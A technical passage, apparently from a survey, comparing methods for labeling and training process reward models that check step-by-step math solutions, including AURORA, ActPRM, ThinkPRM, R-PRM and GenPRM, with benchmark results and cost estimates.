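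The two approaches can be combined. Consensus filtering with QwQ-32B on 100,000 samples scored 52.5 with ordinary Monte Carlo labels and 60.8 with SCAN's. SCAN without a judge scored 56.8, higher than ordinary labels with one, so at this scale cleaning the estimates helped more than adding a strong reasoning model. The better SCAN model tied with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B at 70.1% on Best-of-8, although their ProcessBench scores were 14 points apart. This is another reason to distrust Best-of-8 as a measure of how well a model finds errors.

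In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) give a judge a narrower task. Their raw Monte Carlo labels matched PRM800K's human labels on only 61% to 67% of steps, even when the models generating the completions had up to 32 billion parameters. Many of the errors came from completions that corrected a bad step. So they asked a judge whether a successful completion had explicitly corrected the step being labeled, and counted the completion as a failure if it had. This is easier than deciding whether the mathematics is right, and a 7B judge did about as well as a 14B one.

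A PRM trained on 128,000 solutions with raw labels scored 30.4, and the correction raised this to 44.3. Xie and colleagues then used the PRM to revise its own training labels over several rounds, replacing a label with the PRM's score wherever the two differed by more than a set amount. This brought the PRM to 57.4, though it still accepted only about 61% of sound solutions on the two olympiad-level subsets. The small judge had corrected labels where the completing model recovered from a bad step, but it could not correct those where the model failed to reach the right answer from a good step.

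## AURORA and ActPRM, which rely on model judgments alone

Monte Carlo estimation with eight completions per step and about nine steps per solution needs about 70 completions to label one solution. AURORA and ActPRM instead take every label from a prompted judge. AURORA uses an ordinary language model, asks it the same question in several ways and shows it the reference answer. ActPRM uses a reasoning model, which is a better judge but generates more text, and saves money by sending it only some of the solutions.

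### How AURORA makes its labels

Tan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *AURORA*, wanted a verifier that works on solutions from any language model, whatever its style. Their pipeline has five stages:

1. Five language models write solutions to problems from NuminaMath, a large public collection of competition problems. Varying the prompts adds further variety.
2. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct splits each solution into steps by meaning, so that every step reaches an intermediate conclusion. Splitting at line breaks, the usual method, cuts some models' solutions into fragments.
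3. The same model acts as judge. Its prompt casts it as a teacher marking an exam and contains the problem, the reference answer and the numbered steps. It returns a 1 or a 0 for every step.
4. The judge reads each solution several times with each of three prompts, and the majority verdict counts as that prompt's result. The prompts differ in whether they include a worked example and whether they repeat the whole task.
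5. The label for a step is the average of the prompts' majority verdicts.

Suppose the judge reads the cosine solution from the first section five times with each prompt. It flags the false identity in step 3 four times with the first prompt, three times with the second and twice with the third. The majority verdicts are 0, 0 and 1, so the step gets the label 1/3.

Voting reduces random variation, but it also makes the judge's usual mistakes more frequent. If the judge flags an incorrect step in 40% of its readings, a majority vote over five readings flags it only 32% of the time. Averaging over prompts helps if different wordings lead to different mistakes. When Tan and colleagues compared the labels with human ones, the three prompts did about equally well overall, but each had different strengths. Combining the prompts into a single hard verdict improved the labels only slightly, while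 averaging improved them more.

Unlike the Qwen pipeline, AURORA labels every step, including those after the first error. The prompt instructs the judge to mark a step wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake, even when the step's own algebra is correct.

The verifier, Universal-PRM-7B, starts from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and learns to predict the averaged labels with a squared-error loss. For a random half of the 690,000 training samples, its input also includes the reference answer, so it can check the steps against the known result. Tan and colleagues call this "reverse verification". In their ablation, the verifier did better when given the answer but still worked without it.

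### A verifier that outscores its judge again

AURORA's Universal-PRM-7B scores 74.3 on ProcessBench, just above Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B at 73.5. A better comparison is the PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained from the same base model on unfiltered labels from the same judge, which scored 46.5. AURORA added the reference answer, the repeated readings, more varied solutions and labels for later steps, but no experiment separates their effects. The results table also doesn't show whether Universal-PRM-7B had the reference answer when it scored 74.3, which would make the comparison with Qwen's PRM unfair.

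Tan and colleagues also built a benchmark, UniversalBench, which has human labels for every step and includes long solutions by reasoning models. Universal-PRM-7B scores 74.5 on it, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scores 65.6. The same model split both the training solutions and the shorter benchmark solutions into steps, which weakens the evidence that Universal-PRM-7B is better.

An outside test is more useful. Pandit and colleagues ran Universal-PRM-7B and its judge on the olympiad proofs of Hard2Verify:

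| Model | Wrong steps caught | Correct steps passed | F1, every step | F1, first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, prompted | 15% | 97% | 26.4 | 16.4 |
| Universal-PRM-7B | 48% | 80% | 60.3 | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 28% | 87% | 42.4 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 22% | 90% | 35.5 | 37.3 |

The verifier catches three times as many wrong steps as the judge that labeled its data. It also scores by far the highest of the tested PRMs at judging every step, but both Qwen verifiers are better at finding the first error.

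The labeling rule probably explains this reversal. Hard2Verify also counts every step that builds on a mistake as wrong, and its totals imply that about 80% of the wrong steps come after the first one. Universal-PRM, unlike the Qwen verifiers, was trained on such steps, so a good part of its lead may come from continuing to give low scores after the first error. The first-error scores are also rough, since the published percentages imply that these three PRMs were tested on only 18 error-free solutions.

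### SPARE and the limits of a reference solution

*SPARE*, a 2026 AAAI paper by Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych, used small models to test how much it helps to show the judge a full worked solution rather than only the final answer. The labeling model receives this reference solution and five worked examples of grading, then labels every step of the solution being graded in a single pass. For each step, it identifies the relevant parts of the reference solution, the problem or the other steps, explains its assessment, and then gives a verdict. A step may correspond to several reference steps, or to none if the solution takes a different route.

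The labeling model is no stronger than the verifier, because in the main experiments Llama-3 8B labels the solutions and is then trained on those labels. On 56 hand-labeled MATH solutions, 76.2% of its step labels were correct, about the same as the 76.4% for Monte Carlo estimation. Its single pass used 4,591 tokens on average and took 15.5 seconds, compared with 10,569 tokens and 40.5 seconds for Monte Carlo estimation.

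SPARE and Monte Carlo estimation made different mistakes. For steps that correspond to a single reference step, SPARE caught 70% of the wrong steps and passed 84% of the correct ones, while Monte Carlo estimation caught 85% and passed 67%. Zhang and colleagues' PRMs showed a similar contrast on hard problems. Rizvi and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

The trained verifiers are poor at finding errors. The Llama-3 8B verifier passes 91.6% of the sound MATH solutions in ProcessBench but finds the first error in only 6.1% of the flawed ones, for an F1 of 11.4. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen verifier does better, with F1 scores of 27.1 on MATH, 19.6 on OlympiadBench and 23.9 on Omni-MATH. A PRM trained on human labels scores 62.6, 50.7 and 44.3 on the same three sets. Rizvi and colleagues emphasize that their verifiers needed only about 40,000 training solutions, but an F1 of 11.4 is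 poor however little data the verifier needed.

The drop from catching 70% of wrong steps to finding 6% of first errors is partly because ProcessBench requires the exact step. But the labeling model also had a reference solution, which the verifier lacks. A weak model can detect that a step contradicts the reference without being able to identify why the step is wrong, and the label then depends on information the verifier doesn't have. AURORA's verifier has the same disadvantage, but it is larger than SPARE's Qwen model, specializes in mathematics and was trained on 17 times as many solutions.

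### ActPRM and the choice of what to label

Labels from a strong reasoning model need less help, but each takes about 1,900 tokens. Many of these labels are also wasted, because they only confirm what the verifier has already learned. ActPRM, introduced in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), therefore lets the verifier choose which solutions to label. This approach is called active learning, because the model selects its own training examples.

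The verifier has one shared language model and many scoring heads, each with different random starting values. A penalty in the training loss keeps each head close to its starting values, so that the heads do not all become the same. Accuracy stopped improving at about 32 heads. For each step i, the verifier computes the mean μᵢ of the heads' scores and their standard deviation σᵢ. The first step with a mean below 0.5 is the predicted first error. The solution goes to the judge if any step up to that point meets either condition:

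max(μᵢ, 1 − μᵢ) < 0.95  or  σᵢ > 0.005

The first condition selects steps with middling scores, and the second selects steps on which the heads disagree. If no step has a mean score below 0.5, the rule applies to the whole solution.

Some invented scores for the cosine solution illustrate this. In each row, steps 1 and 2 and the steps after the false identity score 0.99.

| Mean score of step 3, the false identity | Largest standard deviation | Sent to the judge? |
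|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.003 | yes, the score is middling |
| 0.97 | 0.012 | yes, the heads disagree |
| 0.02 | 0.003 | no, and the verifier is right |
| 0.97 | 0.003 | no, and the verifier is wrong |

The verifier trains only on the solutions that go to the judge, so it does not train on the one in the last row.

In the first experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct generated solutions to 100,000 NuminaMath problems. QwQ-32B, the full release that followed QwQ-32B-Preview, labeled the solutions without access to the reference answers. Training on all the labels gave a ProcessBench F1 of 67.3. ActPRM reached the same score with half the labels, 3.3 points higher than training on the same number chosen at random. Its final score was 68.0, with 62.5% of the labels.

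These gains may be slightly too high. Duan and colleagues chose the thresholds by comparing the scores of 12 combinations on ProcessBench itself, though most of the combinations beat random selection. The random baseline was also a checkpoint from partway through the full run, and a separate run designed to end at that budget might have scored higher.

The 67.3 is striking even without any selection, since Zhang and colleagues needed 1.5 million consensus-filtered solutions to reach about the same score. Duan and colleagues attribute the score to the variety of problems in their data. PRM800K contains several times as many samples but covers far fewer problems, and their many-headed verifier scored 56.0 when trained on it. That is close to the 56.5 of an ordinary PRM, so the extra heads alone did not raise the score. The comparison with PRM800K doesn't isolate the effect of problem variety,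 though, because the labels and solutions also differ.

### How much of QwQ-32B's ability the verifier acquired

For the large run, the verifier from the first experiment selected 563,030 of 1,061,763 new solutions (53%) for labeling. After further training on these, ActPRM reached its final score of 75.0, compared with 81.6 for QwQ-32B prompted directly.

| | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
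|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, prompted | 87.1 | 83.4 | 78.7 | 77.1 | 81.6 |
| ActPRM | 81.6 | 79.8 | 71.4 | 67.0 | 75.0 |
| Difference | 5.5 | 3.6 | 7.3 | 10.1 | 6.6 |

A 7B model that generates no text scores within seven points of a 32B model that generates nearly 2,000 tokens per solution. The gap is largest on the hardest problems, where long reasoning should help most.

Duan and colleagues describe the judge's score as an empirical upper bound for the verifiers trained on its labels. That fits ActPRM but not the verifiers whose labels drew on known answers:

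| Verifier | How known answers entered the labels | Judge's F1 | Verifier's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B PRM, judge labels only | not at all | 61.2 | 46.5 |
| ActPRM | not at all | 81.6 | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | through Monte Carlo filtering | 61.2 | 73.5 |
| Universal-PRM-7B | in the judge's prompt | 61.2 | 74.3 |

The two verifiers that had help from reference answers outscored their judge, while the two that relied on the judge's judgments alone scored below it. Four cases that differ in many other ways cannot prove that reference answers made the difference, but the explanation makes sense, because a verifier trained only to imitate a judge has no obvious way to correct the judge's mistakes.

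ActPRM's lead over other verifiers is small. It beats Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B by 1.5 points on ProcessBench and ties with it at 65.5 on PRMBench, a benchmark made by inserting errors into correct solutions. Training Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B further on ActPRM's data raised its scores to 76.0 on ProcessBench and 66.7 on PRMBench. A Hard2Verify result would be more informative, but *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026), a survey of verifier scores, lists none for ActPRM.

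### What the labels cost

Duan and colleagues estimated how many tokens the models had to write to label the data. In their data, solutions averaged 8.8 steps and 625 tokens, and judgments averaged 1,920 tokens. A completion from a random step is about half as long as a full solution, so eight completions per step come to 8.8 × 8 × 625/2, or about 22,000 tokens per solution.

| Verifier | Solutions labeled | Tokens per solution | Total tokens |
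|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 860,000 | 24,000 | 20.7 billion (over 2³⁴) |
| Universal-PRM-7B | 690,000 | 7,700 | 5.3 billion (over 2³²) |
| ActPRM | 624,000 | 1,920 | 1.2 billion |

On these figures, ActPRM's labels took 6% as much compute as Qwen's and a little over a fifth as much as AURORA's. Most of the saving comes from running the judge once per solution and generating no completions, since selecting which solutions to label only about halves the compute.

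The estimate for AURORA is uncertain. It assumes four prompts, the number in the paper's appendix, although the main text mentions three. It leaves out the repeated judgments behind each majority vote, which would multiply the total. It also allows only nine tokens per solution for splitting it into steps, although the splitting model has to write out the whole solution again. Another assumption may make the estimate too high: that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct writes as much per judgment as QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, even though some of AURORA's prompts call for only a list of ones and zeros.

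Counting tokens also treats a 7B model's output as if it took as much compute as a 72B model's. This overstates the compute used by the Qwen pipeline, where 7B models wrote some of the completions. The totals leave out the tokens used to write the solutions, which matters more for ActPRM because it discards nearly half of them unlabeled. Its million solutions took roughly 660 million tokens to write, more than half as many as all its judgments.

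### When training a verifier pays off

Anyone who needs solutions checked can also skip the training and call the judge each time. Let j be the cost of one judgment, N the number of training labels, T the cost of selecting the data and training the verifier, and v the cost of scoring one solution with the verifier. Training is cheaper once the number of solutions to be scored exceeds

(N × j + T) / (j − v)

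Take a 32B judge that writes 3,000 tokens per judgment, and ActPRM's 624,000 labels. Assume that cost is proportional to the number of tokens times the size of the model, whether the model reads or writes them. The costs, in judge tokens, are then:

- Labeling takes 624,000 × 3,000, or 1,872 million.
- Scoring one solution of 625 tokens with a 7B verifier takes 625 × 7/32, or about 137.
- Training takes about three times as much computation per solution as scoring, so one pass over the data costs 256 million.
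- Scoring the 1.16 million candidate solutions to select the data costs 159 million.

The total is 2,287 million. Each solution scored by the verifier instead of the judge saves 2,863, so the savings equal the total after about 800,000 solutions. If the project also has to generate the training solutions, and uses a 72B model for all of them, breaking even takes about 1.4 million solutions.

The length of the judgments has little effect on the break-even point, because longer judgments raise the cost of the labels and of the calls they replace in the same proportion. The break-even point is about 900,000 solutions at 1,920 tokens per judgment, and it approaches 624,000, the number of labels, for very long judgments. Lowering it substantially requires using fewer labels. The verifier from the first experiment, with 62,500 labels and an F1 of 68.0, would break even after about 80,000 solutions.

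Reinforcement learning reaches such numbers quickly. The experiments of Rahman and colleagues produce 272,000 solutions per pass through the data, so the larger verifier would break even in three passes and the smaller one in the first. Best-of-8 on a benchmark of 500 problems requires only 4,000 judgments, too few for either verifier to break even. These break-even points do not account for the 6.6 points of F1 lost by switching from the judge to the verifier.

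### Mistakes the verifier is sure about

Selecting solutions by uncertainty misses the verifier's confident mistakes. If the verifier scores every step of a flawed solution above 0.95 and its heads agree, the solution never reaches the judge and the mistake goes uncorrected. Agreement among the heads is a weak safeguard because they share a language model and learn from the same labels. If that model doesn't distinguish a false identity from a true one, all 32 heads will probably score it as correct.

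ActPRM's results suggest that this does little damage on average. A model trained on all 100,000 labels scored slightly lower than one trained on 62.5% of them (67.3 against 68.0). It should have scored higher if the discarded solutions had contained many correctable mistakes. In a second test, Duan and colleagues trained the same verifier further on 256,000 solutions, drawn either from those it had selected or from the whole pool. The selected solutions gave consistently better results. They also produced a higher training loss, which shows that the verifier had more to learn from them.

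One reason may be that when the verifier is confidently wrong, the judge is often wrong too. Incorrect steps that the judge flags only some of the time should get middling scores, so the rule keeps sending them for labeling. An incorrect step should score above 0.95 mainly when the judge almost always accepts it, in which case another label would only repeat the mistake. This argument depends on the verifier's scores matching how often the judge accepts a step, and they are least likely to match on unfamiliar problems.

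In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) compared the scores of existing PRMs, including a Qwen verifier, with how often a language model reached the right answer. The PRMs overestimated the chance of success, especially for weaker models and for problems from AIME, a hard competition. For some partial solutions, they predicted near-certain success when almost every attempt failed. Because a correct step can still lead to a wrong answer, part of this overestimation does not reflect errors in judging steps. But the pattern suggests that a confidence threshold is least reliable on hard problems, which is also where ActPRM falls furthest behind its judge.

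An older method selects solutions that ActPRM would discard. To collect the human labels for PRM800K, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (*Let's Verify Step by Step*, 2023) looked for solutions that their current PRM rated highly but whose final answer was wrong. Each of these must contain at least one mistake that the PRM had missed. They measured the benefit in a smaller experiment, with a large PRM in place of the human annotators. Four-fifths of the solutions selected in that experiment were highly rated ones with wrong answers, and the rest were the most highly rated of those that remained. They estimated that each label on these solutions was worth about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen ones. The process became unstable when they retrained the selecting model along the way, and they could not identify why.

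The two rules could work together. Where the final answer is known, a program can check it with very little compute, so ActPRM could also send the judge every confidently accepted solution with a wrong answer. This check would miss flawed solutions that reach the right answer, which Zheng and colleagues found to be common on olympiad-level problems.

Duan and colleagues do not report how often the judge contradicted a confident verdict. They could have counted this in the first experiment, where they had QwQ-32B's labels for all 100,000 solutions. In the large run, they did not check the 498,733 discarded solutions. Judging a random 1,000 of them would take about 1.9 million tokens, less than 0.2% of the labeling budget, and would estimate an error rate of 3% to within about one percentage point.

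## ThinkPRM and GenPRM, trained on written verification

For ActPRM, QwQ-32B wrote about 1,920 tokens to judge each solution, but the verifier was trained only on the verdicts. The discarded text contained the recalculations, test cases and doubts behind each verdict. Other projects, including ThinkPRM and GenPRM, keep this kind of text and train generative PRMs to write similar checks before they judge.

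The training loss is then the standard language-modeling loss, −Σ log p(yⱼ | problem, solution, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁), summed over every token yⱼ of the written verification. A typical verification in ThinkPRM's training data has about 1,000 tokens and eight verdicts, so nearly all of the loss comes from the reasoning. During scoring, a generative PRM can show that cos θ = cos(180° − θ) is false by writing out the case θ = 30° and comparing the signs, whereas a discriminative PRM has to detect the error in a single pass.

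### How ThinkPRM gets 1,000 verifications

Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, built ThinkPRM from PRM800K's human labels and a reasoning model's text:

1. QwQ-32B-Preview receives a problem and a full or partial solution from PRM800K. It critiques each step, ends each critique with "correct" or "incorrect", and has instructions to stop at the first error. It writes four such verifications per solution.
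2. A program discards any verification that lacks a readable verdict for some step, runs past 4,096 tokens, or disagrees with a human label on even one step.
3. Sampling ends at 1,000 verifications, split almost evenly between sound and flawed solutions.
4. A smaller reasoning model trains on these texts. The main versions start from 1.5B and 14B Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1.

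To score a solution, ThinkPRM first writes its verification. The program then appends the question of whether the solution is correct, and the score is the probability ThinkPRM assigns to "yes" relative to "no".

The filter can make the training data more accurate than the model that generated it. If QwQ-32B-Preview flags a certain kind of false step in only 40% of its verifications, the filter keeps only those verifications. But if QwQ-32B-Preview never flags an error, the filter discards every verification of it, and the verifier gets no example of how to find it.

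The filter also checks only the verdicts, so a critique that reaches the right verdict for a bad reason passes. Khalifa and colleagues concede that some of these critiques probably remain. They are most likely among critiques of correct steps, since a model that approved every step without thought would pass the filter on every correct solution.

### What goes wrong in unfiltered judgments

The filter has many wrong judgments to remove. Khalifa and colleagues prompted several reasoning models to judge the two olympiad-level subsets of ProcessBench and found that changing a few words in the instructions could move F1 by three to four points. Changing what the prompt asked the model to do had a much larger effect. QwQ-32B-Preview scored 65.4 on OlympiadBench and 69.0 on Omni-MATH when asked to look for the first bad step before giving an overall verdict. With the prompt that produced ThinkPRM's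 training data, which asks for a verdict on every step, it scored 40.1 and 36.6, compared with 39.1 and 32.7 for random guessing.

Many outputs contained no usable verdict, from about 9% for QwQ-32B-Preview to more than half for the 1.5B model. Some models solved the problem themselves instead of checking the solution, then gave their answer in the wrong format. Others kept reconsidering until they ran out of tokens, or repeated themselves endlessly. In one case, the 14B model correctly identified a bad algebraic step in a solution about an infinite continued fraction, then started solving the problem itself. Its algebra correctly gave √2, but its numerical check wrongly gave 2.414, and it went back and forth between the two without returning to the verdict it had already justified.

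Long judgments were also less accurate. The 14B model's accurate judgments mostly took fewer than 3,000 tokens, while the inaccurate ones included a large cluster at 7,000 to 8,000. A length limit therefore removes many inaccurate judgments, but it probably also biases the training data towards solutions that are easy to check.

The verdict can also contradict the analysis. The 14B model's output for one geometry solution flagged a symmetry argument as unjustified and a 45° angle as apparently unexplained, but still accepted the solution "with some reservations". A pipeline that stores only verdicts would record the solution as "correct", without the reservations.

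### ThinkPRM against 712,000 labels

Khalifa and colleagues also trained a discriminative PRM from the same base model on all of PRM800K, which has 712,000 labels on 98,000 solutions. ThinkPRM's 1,000 training verifications contain about 8,000 labels. ThinkPRM scored up to 8 points higher than the discriminative PRM on ProcessBench, and it matched or beat it when choosing among sampled solutions to MATH problems. In beam search, which keeps several partial solutions and extends the ones the verifier rates highest, the 1.5B ThinkPRM scored about 5 points higher.

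ThinkPRM was trained only on mathematics, but it also outperformed the discriminative PRM in other subjects. It led by 8 percentage points on graduate-level physics questions from GPQA-Diamond and by 4.5 points on programming problems from LiveCodeBench. These test sets are small, so the leads amount to about seven of 86 questions and nine of 200 problems. The physics lead was also measured at the largest sample size, 32 solutions per question, where the discriminative PRM's accuracy had dropped sharply.

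This comparison changes both the training data and the way the verifier works. The base models had already learned to reason at length, an ability that a discriminative PRM doesn't use. Some of ThinkPRM's advantage may therefore come from writing out its reasoning, regardless of its training data.

Writing out each verification also uses much of the computation that a trained verifier is meant to save. Most of ThinkPRM's verifications are 1,000 to 5,000 tokens long. If computation is proportional to model size times tokens, a 14B verifier writing 3,000 tokens needs about two-thirds as much computation as QwQ-32B writing its average ActPRM judgment. The 1.5B version needs much less.

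### Does ThinkPRM learn to find errors?

A thousand examples is a small set for learning to check mathematics, so training might mainly teach the model to finish its judgments and state a verdict, without improving its ability to find errors. Comparing scores before and after training partly tests this. The table below shows those scores, averaged over the two olympiad-level subsets.

| Base model | F1, prompted | No usable verdict | F1, after training | No usable verdict |
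|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 5.2 | 53% | 76.0 | 2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 45.3 | 20% | 73.7 | 1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 70.3 | 16% | 86.5 | 2% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 53.1 | 9% | 73.2 | 12% |

These F1 scores are not comparable with the ProcessBench scores elsewhere, because the prompted models answered one yes-or-no question about the whole solution. This task is easier, which is why random guessing scores high.

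Most of the 14B model's gain comes from learning to give a verdict every time. If each missing verdict counts as a wrong answer, and the model would have judged those solutions as accurately as the rest, supplying the missing verdicts would raise its score from 70.3 to about 84, close to the 86.5 it reached after training. With the prompt that asks for the first bad step, the untrained model scored 77.2 with 17% of verdicts missing, and the same arithmetic gives about 93. That estimate is surely too high, since models tend to get stuck on the solutions that are hardest to check, but it shows that the base model already had considerable ability. Even before training on QwQ-32B-Preview's text, the model was a better judge than QwQ, so it was hardly learning from a stronger teacher.

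Missing verdicts cannot explain the other three rows. The same correction would raise the 7B model's score only to about 56 and the 1.5B model's to 11. QwQ-32B-Preview gained 20 points from training on its own filtered text, while its share of missing verdicts rose slightly. It learned from no other model, so the gain must come from the human labels used to select its better verifications. A better prompt would have produced much of this gain, since the prompt asking for the first bad step had already raised its score to 67.2.

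The filtering experiment is the best evidence that the content of the examples matters. Khalifa and colleagues collected 65,000 verifications that matched the human step labels, and 128,000 that passed a looser filter, which checked only whether the last verdict matched the correctness of the final answer. In the cosine example, the looser filter would keep a verification that approved the false identity in step 3 and objected only to the conclusion. They trained a 1.5B model on each set, and the model trained on the smaller set guided beam search much better. Both sets teach a model to finish and to give verdicts in the right format, so those skills alone would not produce this difference.

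Judging by the two totals, QwQ-32B-Preview misjudged at least one step in about half of the verifications where it reached the right overall verdict. This estimate assumes that nearly every verification that passed the strict filter would also have passed the loose one.

Training on the 65,000 verifications instead of 1,000 improved results on MATH but lowered them outside mathematics. The first thousand examples probably mostly draw out an ability the model already has, while further examples teach it more about checking this kind of solution and make it generalize somewhat less well.

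### The dependence on human labels

ThinkPRM needs few labels, but it still depends on human annotation, since people had to label PRM800K before the filter could work. The figure of 8,000 labels counts only those in verifications that passed the filter, although the filter also used labels to reject the rest. If the larger run sampled four verifications for each of the 98,000 solutions, the 65,000 that passed were about 17% of the total. At that rate, getting 1,000 verifications takes some 6,000 attempts on about 1,500 solutions, which need perhaps 12,000 labels. That is still a small enough annotation job for a team to take on in a new field.

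Khalifa and colleagues suggest using Monte Carlo estimates where no human labels exist, but did not test this. Doing so is risky because a verification must match the label on every step, so a wrong label excludes good verifications of that solution and lets in bad ones that make the same mistake. *GenPRM* does use Monte Carlo labels this way, with a correction for their best-known fault.

### Verdicts that influence later verdicts

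A generative PRM conditions each verdict on the ones it has already written. Khalifa and colleagues noticed that once ThinkPRM had labeled a step incorrect, it became more likely to label later steps incorrect too. They named this *step label interference* but did not measure the size of the effect.

How much this interference matters depends on how the verdicts are used. It does no harm when only the first error counts, because later verdicts are ignored. On a benchmark like Hard2Verify, where every step that builds on a mistake counts as wrong, it could even help after a real error. But if the verifier wrongly rejects step 2 of a correct nine-step solution, interference can lead it to reject steps 3 to 9 as well, and averaging the step scores will then make the whole solution look bad instead of showing one doubtful step. A discriminative PRM also reads the earlier steps, but not its own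 scores for them.

The final score has a related weakness. After writing a thousand tokens of verification that end in approval, the verifier is almost certain to output "yes", so scores cluster near 0 and 1 and do little to rank the solutions it accepts. Averaging scores over several verifications helps. With four verifications per partial solution, the 1.5B ThinkPRM gained more than 5 points in beam search.

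### R-PRM and the labeling model's leniency

ThinkPRM started from reasoning models, whereas *R-PRM* started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which is not one. Its first training texts came from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a much larger model that also lacks long reasoning. Llama wrote four analyses of each PRM800K step. Its prompt was to review the previous steps, explain what the current step does, trace where its data come from, and check its consistency and calculations before answering "yes" or "no". About 289,000 analyses whose verdict matched the human label became training data.

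The R-PRM team then used the analyses with wrong verdicts as well, through direct preference optimization (DPO). This method trains on pairs of texts about the same step, here one with the right verdict (Yʷ) and one with the wrong verdict (Yˡ), and minimizes

−log σ( β log [π(Yʷ)/π₀(Yʷ)] − β log [π(Yˡ)/π₀(Yˡ)] )

where π is the probability that the current model gives to a text, π₀ is the probability before this stage, β sets the strength of the preference, and σ is the logistic function. The loss falls as the model comes to favor the right analysis over the wrong one more than it did before. An ordinary pipeline would pass on the labeling model's mistakes as labels, but here they become examples of what to avoid.

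| Verifier | First errors found | Sound solutions passed | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, prompted | 43% | 94% | 57.4 |
| Same 7B base, PRM800K verdicts only | 42% | 90% | 56.5 |
| R-PRM, trained on analyses | 54% | 83% | 65.2 |
| R-PRM, after DPO | 65% | 77% | 70.4 |

The percentages are averages over the four subsets, and the Llama and R-PRM rows combine ten analyses. Two more rounds of DPO on R-PRM's own analyses brought the score to 74.1.

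Llama's main fault as a judge is leniency, which R-PRM did not pick up. If anything, R-PRM is too strict, since after DPO it accepts only two-thirds of the sound solutions to the hardest problems. *R-PRM* presents the model's lead over Llama as proof that the method goes beyond distillation. That is fair, but the human labels supplied what Llama lacked, as known answers did for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and AURORA, whose verifiers also outscored their judges.

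The second and third rows come closer to isolating the value of written analysis, because they share a base model and a source of human labels. R-PRM scores 8.7 points higher, but it also had ten readings of each step. With a single reading, even the version after DPO scores 61.3, which reduces its advantage over verdicts alone to about 5 points.

In one ProcessBench case, R-PRM's written verification caught an error that two other PRMs missed. The problem asks for the smallest two-digit prime that stops being prime when its digits are reversed. The answer is 19, since 91 = 7 × 13. The solution identifies 19 as prime but never reverses it, and settles on 23. Everything in the step about 23 is true, and the PRM trained on verdicts alone scored that step 0.86, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored it 0.99. R-PRM rechecked the earlier candidates, found the omission, and scored the step 0.05.

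This takes less time than one might expect. On one H100 processor, R-PRM checks a ProcessBench solution in 0.18 seconds with one analysis per step and 0.52 seconds with four. Eight H100s would score 1,024 solutions, a typical batch in reinforcement learning, in 23 seconds with one analysis per step and 67 seconds with four.

### How GenPRM labels a step by its effect

*GenPRM* uses no human labels. It starts from 7,500 MATH problems with known answers and samples up to 2,048 solutions to each, so that most problems have both correct and incorrect solutions. A 7B model then completes each solution from every step, 32 to 128 times depending on the problem's difficulty.

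The usual hard label excuses errors that the completing model can repair. GenPRM's *relative progress estimation* instead asks how much the step changed the chance of success:

Pₜ = (share of completions that succeed after step t) / (share that succeed before step t)

The step counts as correct if Pₜ is at least 0.8. Once no completion succeeds, all later steps count as failures.

In the invented counts for the cosine problem, successful completions fell from seven of eight after step 2 to two of eight after the false identity in step 3. The relative progress of step 3 is 2/7, or 0.29, so the new rule rejects it, while the usual rule accepts it. Step 2 lowered the count from eight to seven, so its relative progress is 0.88 and it passes. SCAN also corrects for difficulty, but it divides by the success rate from the start of the problem, so it does not isolate the effect of a single step.

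The ratio is unreliable when success is rare. Suppose the true success rate is 10% both before and after a sound step, and each rate is estimated from 64 completions. Chance alone will push the ratio below 0.8 about a third of the time, compared with about a tenth of the time if the true rate is 50%. The rule also measures a step's usefulness, so it can reject a valid step that leads to a harder solution.

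The threshold of 0.8 leaves some room for such noise. GenPRM-7B scored 75.2 on ProcessBench with this threshold, 72.3 with a strict threshold of 1, and 73.2 with the usual hard labels. The two-point gain over hard labels is modest, and it was measured on the same benchmark as the final results. The later filtering may already have removed most of the errors that the new rule corrects.

### Analyses, code and the final filter

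QwQ-32B next writes an analysis of each step and a short Python program to check it. The pipeline runs the program and returns the output to QwQ-32B, which can then correct its analysis before giving a verdict. If QwQ-32B's verdict differs from the relative-progress label on any step, the pipeline discards the whole solution. About half of the solutions passed this filter, leaving 23,000 examples.

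GenPRM-7B, trained on these, scores 75.2 on ProcessBench with one reading and 80.5 with a vote of eight. QwQ-32B scores 83.7 in the same comparison. An experiment on the components shows where the verifier's ability lies:

| What the verifier writes before its verdict | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.0 |
| Code, with its output | 69.6 |
| Analysis | 78.8 |
| Analysis and code, with its output | 80.5 |

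Each row is a separately trained verifier, and all but the first use a vote of eight. Code adds almost 10 points on its own, but less than 2 when combined with a written analysis. A written analysis can usually do what a program can, such as check arithmetic or test an identity at a few values, but few programs can check whether an argument has skipped a case.

The first row used the same 23,000 examples with the text removed, so the written text adds 15 points with one reading. As with ThinkPRM, this gain combines what the verifier learned from the text with the benefit of writing at all. A result from Ding and colleagues helps to separate the two. They measured 53.4 for a prompted 7B reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, apparently the same model that GenPRM-7B started from. If so, training added about 22 points beyond the ability to write, though some of that may again be tidying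 up.

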